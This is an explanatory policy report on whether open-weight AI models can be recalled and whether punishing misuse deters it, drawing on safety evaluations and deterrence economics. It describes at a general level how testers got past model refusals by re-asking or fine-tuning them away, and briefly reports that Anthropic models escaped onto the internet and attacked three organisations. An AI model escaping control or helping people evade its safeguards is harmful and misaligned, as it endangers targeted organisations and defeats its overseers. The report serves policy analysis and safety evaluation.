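# Open-weight release of dangerous AI models: why it cannot be undone, and whether punishing misuse afterwards can deter it

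## What is an open-weight model, and why is its misuse in dispute?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. They determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chat website or a paid connection for programmers. Anthropic's Claude is closed, while Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and the GLM series, from the Chinese company Z.ai, are open-weight.

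The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of openness, from models that nobody outside the company can access, through hosted services, to releases that include the weights, training data and code. People often call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can run and alter these models without knowing what data they were trained on.

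Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device, while others need specialised hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and is far too big for a laptop, but a user can rent suitable machines from a cloud company.

A user who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, or a university on a language with few speakers. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what it cost to build the model, and it can change which requests the model refuses as well as what it is good at.

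### The same request, hosted and downloaded

Developers use safeguards to try to prevent misuse, meaning unlawful harm done with a model. They train the model to decline harmful requests, which builds a safeguard into the weights. They also add safeguards outside the model by monitoring use, running classifiers (smaller programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content) and banning offending accounts.

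Suppose a man with little technical skill wants to break into an accounting firm whose remote-login software has a known flaw. He asks a hosted model to write a program that exploits the flaw. The model may refuse. If it doesn't, a classifier may block the answer, and the developer has a record of the request and the account that sent it. If he finds a wording that gets past both, the developer can close that gap for every user at once.

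Now he puts the same request to a model he has downloaded. The developer never learns of it. No classifier runs unless he installs one, and there is no account to ban. If the model refuses, he can ask again. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported getting past the occasional refusals of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro this way. If asking again fails, he can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

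Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the safeguards on hosted models at a high rate, but the difference between hosted and open-weight models looks large in practice. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that did not work on safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but testers with no product to sell found something similar. The non-profit SaferAI gave the earlier GLM-5.2 a series of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 also helped British and American government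 testers with hacking operations without objection.

This is partly due to choices these developers made. Z.ai or Moonshot could have trained their models to refuse harmful requests more firmly. But a determined person with the weights could then have trained the refusals out again, so the extra training would mostly have stopped casual misusers.

### Which models are dangerous

In this report, a dangerous model is one that gives substantial uplift to someone attempting serious harm, meaning that it helps them far more than a search engine, a textbook or an older model would. Any capable model can also help someone write a nasty email, but no government proposes to stop a release over that. Most of the discussion concerns three kinds of serious harm, which differ enormously in scale.

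Mass-produced abuse covers fraud, blackmail and sexual images of real people made without their consent. Each act hurts one person or a few, sometimes very badly, and someone misusing a model can repeat it thousands of times. Bengio and colleagues consider these harms well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are.

A serious cyberattack can stop a hospital or a company from working, and a flaw in popular software exposes everyone who runs it. Open models can already help attackers exploit such flaws. When a browser's developers repair a flaw, the corrected code may become public before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study it to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks on six releases,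 for roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and in August it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The bypass rates that Fasano and colleagues published in late September suggest that the delay achieved little.

Biological and chemical weapons are the most severe form of misuse, because a single success with a contagious agent could kill people in many countries. The evidence that models help people make these weapons is thinner. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is weaker evidence than a test showing that the models do help. SaferAI's result is also limited, since a model that never refuses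 a biology question may still answer it badly.

Whether a remedy is adequate depends on the scale of the harm. A penalty that deters nine in ten fraudsters does a great deal of good, but if it deters nine in ten people trying to start an epidemic, the tenth can still start one.

Releasing a dangerous model adds little risk if misusers can already get the same help elsewhere. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds to what closed models, earlier releases and other tools already allow. Bengio and colleagues warn that judging each release by its marginal risk can mislead over time, because a series of acceptable increases can add up to a large one.

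### How far open models trail closed ones

Marginal risk depends heavily on how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. Three estimates from the second half of 2026 put the lag between three and seven months, though they measure different things.

AISI's July estimate covers only hacking ability, where GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, which AISI grades from novice to expert. The 7-month figure comes from simulated computer networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far into it as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the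 network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the live defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 in the same weeks and also found that its hacking ability matched that of a closed model from February 2026. CAISI judged its overall ability to be level with that of a model from December 2025, so the open model was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

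In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3, by then the top open model on the group's index of cyber ability, matched the level the closed frontier had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The gap may have widened again since July, but this estimate doesn't establish that, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. AISI had cautioned that its own figure could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

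The December figure is about general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took scores that combine many benchmarks and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score. On 3 December the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka adds that the true lag may be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

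The lag gives people who defend computer systems time to use the best closed models, if they have access, to look for flaws and repair them before similar ability becomes available without safeguards. A few months is not long for that work, and the open model tends to be cheap to run once it arrives. AISI put the cost of one long attack run at about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

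### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Until then, nobody outside the company could inspect, modify or run the model (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Moonshot released the weights on schedule on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a licence that lets users download and alter them (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026).

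In the eleven days between, the model became a political matter in Washington. It performed nearly as well as the best American systems at a much lower price, and on 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. The public argument was about open weights, although the reported target was Chinese models and not open weights as such. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) observed that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models, and that most of the Chinese models happened to be open.

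On 24 July a group of companies led by Microsoft published an open letter defending open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the developer loses control on release, and that altered versions are hard to trace. The signatories argue that these risks do not justify prohibition, because attackers will use advanced AI regardless and defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can be stolen, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

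Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed, replied three days later. He wrote that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". But he considered open-weight models potentially more dangerous than closed ones, because they are very hard to guard or monitor and nobody can withdraw them. He also disputed that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it takes years even when all goes well. He asked for mandatory safety tests before the release of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and accepted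 that the testing would work only if it were global and included China.

Both camps had money at stake. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed-model business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them, so all three companies profit when such models spread.

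The companies can cite a real case in cybersecurity. Just Security reports that Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse and respond to an intrusion that summer. The companies' point about closed models also finds support in the same article, which says that Anthropic's own models had escaped onto the internet and attacked three organisations, and that Anthropic found out only days or weeks later. Neither episode bears on disease, which is Amodei's strongest example. The companies may well be right about hacking but wrong about disease, because defenders with a good model can patch software quickly, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute.

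In August the White House settled on a framework for voluntary cooperation before models are released, rather than a ban. It did not plan to publish the framework, which states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

That did not settle how to deal with misuse. A government can punish the misuser, which leaves lawful users alone. It can make the developer pay for the damage, though Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear who should be responsible for a model that somebody else has altered. Or it can control the release itself, by requiring tests or by claiming a power to block publication. The choice matters much more because a developer cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, since copies are soon on private machines beyond its reach. Punishment and damages therefore come only after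 someone has been hurt, and the model remains in circulation. A government that wants to stop a release has to decide before anyone has seen what the public will do with the model.

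## Why can a released model not be recalled?

A developer can delete its own copy of a published model and take down the download page, but it cannot delete other people's copies. Each download is a complete model that runs without contacting the developer, so it keeps working even if the developer changes its mind or goes out of business.

Hardly anyone disputes that a released model cannot be recalled. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, treats model weights like any other data on the internet, whose release nobody can feasibly reverse. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open releases "one-directional", because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. They say this even though some of them work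 for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and would gain from playing the problem down.

### From one upload to many copies

A release usually starts with one upload to a site such as Hugging Face. The people who download the files include researchers, hobbyists and companies that will run the model for paying customers. Some of them re-upload the files to other sites, known as mirrors. Others share them over a peer-to-peer network such as BitTorrent, where users who have a file send pieces of it directly to users downloading it. A site can delete a page after a complaint, but BitTorrent has no central page to delete, so a file stays available as long as somebody keeps sharing it.

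Copying doesn't degrade the model. Anyone can check a copy by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. If the hash matches the original's, the copy is as good as the original.

People also make altered versions of a released model. They often compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that it fits on cheaper machines. Compressing a model with 65 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from about 130 gigabytes to 33, usually with some loss of quality. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe how users also train a model further, merge it with others or build it into an agent that operates software by itself, and then upload the result for someone else to change again. Public sites now host millions of models, and a large share of them descend from a fairly small number of original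 releases.

Users can also remove the safeguards built into the weights, so Toh and Jain conclude that testing the original model reveals little about modified versions, which nobody has to test before people use them. Tse and colleagues point out that further training on harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service may make it less safe without noticing.

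The licence usually doesn't let the developer withdraw the model either. Many developers use standard software licences such as Apache 2.0, which irrevocably permits use and copying. They can release the next version under stricter terms, but anyone may keep using and sharing the old one. Some other licences forbid harmful uses, and a user who breaks the terms can lose the right to use the model. The developer then has grounds to sue that user, if it can find them, but this doesn't stop the user's copy from running.

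### What the developer loses with each copy

While a developer hosts a model, it can watch how people use it and intervene. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the publication of weights as the point at which these powers end. For each copy that someone has downloaded, the developer loses five things:

- It cannot see what anyone does with the copy. Tse and colleagues add that it therefore cannot spot patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use back to its source.
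- It cannot ban a user, or limit how many requests one person makes.
- It cannot repair faults. It can publish a corrected version, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, it cannot guarantee that anyone will install it. Companies that have built products on the faulty version inherit the fault.
- It cannot update the safeguards. When somebody discovers a new way around them, every existing copy stays open to it.
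- It cannot switch the copy off.

A company that runs an open-weight model for customers has most of these powers over its own service. It can keep records, add a classifier and close accounts. But the developer does not get these powers back, and someone who loses an account for misuse can try another company or rent a machine and run the model themselves.

### Attempts to take a model back

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. It did not intend to release the weights to the public. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to all the model's files on the message board 4chan, and users quickly put them on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

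Meta answered with takedown notices under copyright law. In a notice of 20 March to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Meta (2023) named a single project, llama-dl, and alleged that all or most of the copies other users had made of it infringed too. GitHub acted against the whole family of 403 projects, but this did not affect the BitTorrent copies or the files on anyone's hard drive. An uploader can also object to a takedown. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the files unless the copyright owner has gone to court, so a developer facing many uploaders who object would need many lawsuits.

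By then the model was also getting easier to run. Mondaq's *LLaMA Drama* records that hobbyists ran the version with 65 billion weights on a single data-centre chip, and the one with 13 billion on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes of memory. In June two US senators complained to Meta that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world", Senator Josh Hawley's office reported in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023). Hugging Face still hosts a copy of the smallest version as *llama 7b*, and lists 10 downloads in the last month.

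Meta had a stronger legal position than most developers would have. It had never licensed the weights to the public, so it could call the copies unauthorised. A developer that deliberately publishes a model under an irrevocable licence cannot make that argument. Even Meta's claim was open to challenge, because it was unclear whether copyright protects weights.

The New York company Runway deliberately released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022, with funding from another company, Stability AI. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak, then withdrew the request after Hugging Face had made it public in a discussion headed *Legal issue(s)*. Over the next two years the model became notorious because people used it to make sexual images of children. On 29 August 2024, a few days after a researcher asked Runway why the model was still available, the company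 removed it from Hugging Face. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

*Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024) reports that users had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the preceding month, making it the most popular image generator on the site. The model was still available on Civitai, another model-sharing site, along with hundreds of versions derived from it. Civitai said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

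Volunteers also had a copy of the model on Hugging Face by 7 September, nine days after the removal. Another copy, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, has the same hash as the file Runway uploaded. In the forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 asked for help with the missing page, and another user replied with the address of the volunteers' copy.

The removal may still have reduced downloads. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page lists 2.36 million beside the volunteers' copy, which appears to be a monthly download count. That would be about 60% below the 6 million of August 2024. But the comparison is rough, because it leaves out every other copy, including Comfy-Org's, and downloads might have fallen anyway as the model aged. Download counts also don't measure how many people downloaded the model, since one program can fetch the same file many times.

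Nobody appears to have properly measured the effect of delisting. Bengio and colleagues consider it a significant barrier to many casual misusers, which is plausible, but their only source is the Hugging Face page of one model, GPT-4chan. A later case suggests that delisting can move models from one site to another. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, many of which people had used to make sexual images without consent. Users then uploaded saved copies of more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

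### A closed model, switched off and on again

Unlike a released open-weight model, a closed model can be withdrawn by its developer. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

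The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The models had been off for nearly three weeks. They returned with a new classifier meant to block attempts to exploit them, according to *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* (Kanchwala, 2026). Anthropic had used at least two of the powers that a developer gives up by releasing open weights: it switched the models off everywhere, and it changed their safeguards before anyone could use them again.

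It is unclear whether the order was sensible. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government gave no details of its concern, which the company understood to be a method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. It adds that a demonstration of the method, which Anthropic had reviewed, turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. If that is right, customers lost weeks of use for very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the problem as small, but the power to withdraw a model can be misused or used clumsily, and people who run their own copy of an open model don't face that risk.

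If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order could have stopped the company from handing out more copies, but it would not have affected the copies people already had.

Recalling a closed model also has limits. Switching it off does not take back its earlier answers, so an attacker keeps any program it has written for him. And a developer can withdraw a closed model only while its weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they warn that security at some companies may not hold against sophisticated attackers. Meta restricted access to LLaMA but lost control of the weights within a week.

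### How old weights gain new abilities

A model can become more dangerous after its release, even if its weights don't change, because people find better ways to use it. This can happen even if the developer tested the model honestly and found nothing alarming.

Training models to reason at length before they answer is a good example. In September 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba published an open-weight model called Qwen2.5-32B. Early the next year, researchers led by Niklas Muennighoff trained it on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The training raised its score on a mathematics competition paper from 8 of 30 problems to 15, and the score reached 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer. The worked reasoning came from a Google model that did not exist when Alibaba published Qwen2.5-32B, so Alibaba could not have run this test before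 release.

An improvement in competition mathematics is harmless, but a similar improvement in hacking or biology would not be. Some developers try to account for such improvements before release. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them for harmful tasks and reported that these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. This is a much tougher test than prompting the original model, because it imitates what a misuser with the weights would do. However, it covers only the training methods that OpenAI knew about at the time.

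Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Others may still be able to add the missing knowledge after release. The developers of Evo, a model trained on DNA and released in early 2024, left out viruses that infect humans. Less than a month later, somebody had trained it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which do infect humans, according to a comment by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that NTIA quotes. These viruses are not known to cause disease, and doctors use them to deliver gene therapy, so the case is evidence of how quickly someone can undo a developer's choice, not of an attempt to make a weapon.

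How much this adds to the danger depends on what other models are available. A new training method usually works on new models too, so a misuser who can download a better model has little reason to improve an old one. For example, DeepSeek had already released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned at length, in January 2025, so the improved Qwen2.5-32B gave misusers little that they could not get elsewhere. Improvements to old models would matter far more if developers stopped releasing the weights of new ones. The last strong open model would then be the best one misusers could get, and they would keep improving it while nobody could withdraw it.

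### What still limits a model after release

Releasing a model is irreversible in that nobody can collect all the copies. The hardware needed to run it, its removal from hosting sites, and its age all limit what misusers can do with it, though each is less effective than it first appears.

Hardware matters most for the largest models. Even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them requires 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the model needs more memory while it runs. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from such models is concentrated among well-resourced actors because of the equipment and skill needed to run and retrain them.

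This is only partly convincing. A misuser can rent the chips or buy access from a company that already runs the model, and AISI's attack runs showed how little a single use costs. A person who wants a set of instructions and some help when things go wrong needs very little computing power, while a gang that wants to attack thousands of companies at once needs a lot. Hardware therefore limits the number of attacks more than it prevents any particular one. That reduces the harm from fraud and hacking, where total harm depends on the number of attacks, but it protects much less against someone who needs to succeed only once with a contagious disease.

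The hardware barrier also gets lower with time. LLaMA first ran on data-centre equipment, but within months of the leak people could run it on a laptop. A model dozens of times larger will take longer to reach that point, and may lose some of its ability when compressed, but chips get cheaper and compression methods improve. For the largest models, then, hardware mostly delays private use at home.

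Delisting a model prevents some harm, because some people who would have tried it on impulse will give up when they can't find it and never come back. But it barely slows down someone who is prepared to ask on a forum or search a second site, as the Stable Diffusion case showed.

Whether a released model becomes less dangerous with age is harder to judge. LLaMA's smallest version has almost no users left, because anyone can get a better model for free. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 was nearly two years old when people were downloading it 6 million times a month. It remained popular with misusers partly because its filters were weaker than those in later versions. People abandon an old model when a newer one does what they want better, and if the newer one is also open, the danger continues with that model.

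An old model becomes less dangerous as defences improve. Developers constantly repair software flaws, so a model that could break into most companies' systems in 2026 may be able to exploit far fewer flaws in 2030, at least at companies that install their updates. Defences against disease improve much more slowly, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus today could still help in ten years.

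## Why rely on punishment, and what must hold for it to deter?

Nobody can take back a released model, but courts can still punish a person who misuses it. Many defenders of open-weight models want the law to punish misuse rather than regulate development. They argue that this puts the burden on wrongdoers and spares developers and lawful users.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes the fullest version of the argument. It invests in AI companies, so it stands to lose money if rules slow them down. But people without such investments accept much of the argument, and a good deal of it is right.

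### The case for punishing use

If someone attacks a neighbour with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate how companies make hammers. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues on the firm's site that the law should treat AI the same way. He adds that the internet developed under this approach, with lawmakers regulating websites and browsers but not the underlying protocols, the shared technical rules that carry web pages and email.

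Perault also points out that most of the necessary law already exists. Statutes on fraud and civil rights contain no exception for people who use AI. A man who breaks into an accounting firm's computers commits a crime whether he wrote the program or had a model write it. Prosecutors can charge him with an existing offence, though they may need technical training to build the case.

Rules on development also require somebody to predict misuse. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* calls this a "bank shot", because asking every builder of a general-purpose tool to assess how fraudsters might use it is a less direct way to tackle fraud than prosecuting fraudsters. The guide argues that if developers were liable for whatever their users did, they would refuse broad categories of requests to be safe, making the tool much less useful to everyone else.

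Small companies would find such rules hardest to meet, since they can't assign dozens of lawyers to them. Open release would suffer too, because developers have so little control over what people do with their copies. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024 that would have required developers to guard against the misuse or modification of their models for certain harmful purposes. They also warn that any law requiring a developer to revoke a licence would ban open release in practice, since open licences are irrevocable. They therefore treat the irreversibility of release as a reason not to impose duties that a developer could never carry out afterwards, though others treat it as a reason to act before release.

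The firm says it has a strong interest in an AI industry that the public trusts, because its funds run for 10 to 20 years. This is partly true, but a fund does not pay for the harm a stranger does with a model that one of its companies released. Under the firm's proposal, the company usually wouldn't pay either.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, has no such investments to protect, though he has spent much of his career on open-source software. In *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), he observes that anyone can use Drupal to run a fraudulent website, and that the site's owner is then responsible, not the people who wrote the code. He would likewise let developers publish models by default and hold users responsible for deliberate misuse. But he doesn't want to rely on punishment alone. He compares AI to road safety, where carmakers have to meet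 standards, drivers have to pass a test, and a bar can lose its licence. He would give developers duties on testing, and give companies that build products duties on what a model may do without a person's approval.

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) offers the best theoretical support for relying on punishment, though it is not about AI. It explains why societies so often wait for harm before they act. Most dangerous behaviour hurts nobody, and Shavell suggests that if courts had to judge all of it, they would face at least a thousand times as many cases as they get from accidents that injure someone. They would also judge those cases badly, because harm is evidence that an act was dangerous, and officials who act in advance don't have that evidence.

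Shavell also lists things that governments control before anyone is hurt, including drugs, food, lifts and nuclear reactors, so the hammer is a selective example. The first item in a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* is to punish harmful uses of AI, but the firm also suggests that a federal office could test what models contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

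The firm also concedes in its guide that liability rules become "paper tigers" unless enforcers have the money, staff and expertise to use them. This concession is significant because the whole proposal depends on misusers expecting a penalty.

### Becker's arithmetic

The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of deterrence in 1968, in an essay reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker assumed that criminals have much the same basic motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. A person commits an offence if he expects to do better from it than from spending his time on something else. In its simplest form, a penalty deters him when

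p × S > G

Here p is the chance that he is punished, S is what he would lose from the penalty, and G is what he gains from the offence. S covers more than fines. Becker puts a money value on a prison sentence by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner places on his freedom. G can include satisfaction as well as money.

Suppose a man expects to make $50,000 by breaking into a company and demanding a ransom, and a conviction would cost him the equivalent of $500,000. If his chance of punishment is 30%, the expected penalty is $150,000, three times his expected gain, and he has good reason not to do it. If the chance is 0.3%, the expected penalty is $1,500, and the crime looks well worth the risk. To deter him at that chance through severity alone, the penalty S would have to exceed $16.7 million. With the original penalty of $500,000, the chance of punishment p would have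 to exceed 10%.

The formula assumes that the offender is indifferent to risk. People who dislike risk need less of a threat to deter them, and people who enjoy it need more. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *law, public enforcement of* (2008), a government can deter offenders who dislike risk just as well with a smaller expected fine, as long as it raises the fine itself.

Open weights can change G and p, but not S, which the law sets. They can raise G because a cheap model does work that the man would otherwise have had to learn to do or pay for. They can lower p because no developer holds a record of his requests, but p does not fall to zero, since he still leaves other traces, such as the ransom payment.

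A government can raise S to make up for a low p, but only up to a point. Raising S is cheaper than hiring detectives, and Becker shows that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the state could save money by letting p fall almost to zero and raising S to match. He notes that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to combine savage punishments with a low chance of capture. But the ransom case shows how quickly this becomes impractical. A penalty of $16.7 million is more than 300 times the man's gain. Few people have that much to lose, and a prison sentence can't last longer than the offender's life. Such a penalty would also be hard to reconcile with a16z's guide, in which the firm calls for penalties in proportion to the harm.

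### Why longer sentences rarely make up for a low chance of arrest

In the formula, doubling S has the same effect as doubling p, but real offenders don't seem to behave that way. Durlauf and Nagin find overwhelming evidence that punishment deters crime in a range of settings, which supports the basic idea of punishing misuse. But they find little evidence that more severe punishment deters much more, and very substantial evidence that more certain punishment does.

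The criminologist Daniel Nagin picks out the studies he finds most convincing in *Deterrence* (Nagin). Three of them test severity fairly directly:

- In Richmond, Virginia, a programme called Project Exile sent people with criminal records who committed gun crimes to federal courts, where they faced much longer sentences. Raphael and Ludwig compared Richmond's gun homicides with those of similar cities, and its adult homicide arrests with its juvenile ones. They found no apparent deterrent effect.
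- In Florida, Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when young people move from juvenile courts to harsher adult ones. The drop was tiny and nowhere near statistically significant.
- In California, a third conviction for certain serious crimes could mean 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok studied people who already had two such convictions. They compared them with people who had stood trial for a second but been convicted of something lesser. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group facing the long sentence, but the cost of so much imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

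In a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when the alternative was a short but almost certain stay in jail. Nagin concludes that lengthening a prison sentence can deter if the sentence is short, but does very little if it is already long.

He also thinks that the chance of arrest matters more than what happens afterwards. Someone who is arrested can lose their job, their friends and their family's respect, even if the court is lenient. Hjalmarsson found that young American men raised their estimate of the risk of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when the law began treating them as adults, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed less crime. This may be partly because they expected harsher treatment after an arrest but didn't think an arrest was any more likely.

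*Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025) also ranks certainty of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by speed and then severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, which researchers have studied far less, partly because it is hard to measure. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, concludes from Nagin's work that even draconian punishment is ineffective when criminals see little chance of getting caught.

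None of these studies involved AI, and most concerned offences such as car theft and gun crime. Their findings may be even less encouraging for open models, because police deter street crime partly by being present where it tends to happen, and they can't do that in private homes where people run downloaded models. Deterrence also depends on how likely offenders think they are to be arrested. Someone who believes that a private copy leaves no trace may misuse it even if that belief is wrong. Arrests might correct the belief if police can make them and they are well publicised.

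### When liability works better than regulation

Becker's model is about crime. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) considers more broadly when a society should make people pay for the harm they cause (liability) and when it should tell them in advance what to do (regulation). He identifies four factors that decide this: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible can pay, whether they are likely to be sued, and what each approach costs to administer.

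Liability is suited to risks that private parties understand better than the government does. Misuse fits this description fairly well, because the misuser knows what he is planning and officials can't pick him out from everyone else who downloaded the same file. But officials may know more than users, and sometimes more than a small developer, about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Shavell gives the example of an insecticide that the state knows causes cancer but its users think is harmless. The threat of damages doesn't change the users' behaviour, so the state may do better to prevent the insecticide's use, unless it can warn them.

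A government also learns less that it can use by waiting for an open-weight model to cause harm. With most products, it can learn from the first injuries what to take off the market. It cannot recall an open-weight model, so it can use what it learns only when deciding about the next release.

A misuser may also never face a lawsuit or be unable to pay, and both weaken liability. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a person who might cause harm h takes account only of

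q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance of a lawsuit and y is everything he owns. The expression min(h, y) means whichever is smaller. If he is certain to face a lawsuit and rich enough to pay, he takes the whole harm into account. Otherwise he takes too little care.

Regulation is also imperfect in this model, because the regulator can't see how much risk each person poses. It therefore sets one standard for everybody, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Similarly, a testing rule designed for the largest AI models could burden a university that publishes a small, harmless one. Shavell therefore finds that combining regulation with liability is often best. But if q or y is low enough, adding liability has no effect, because nobody takes more care than the rule requires.

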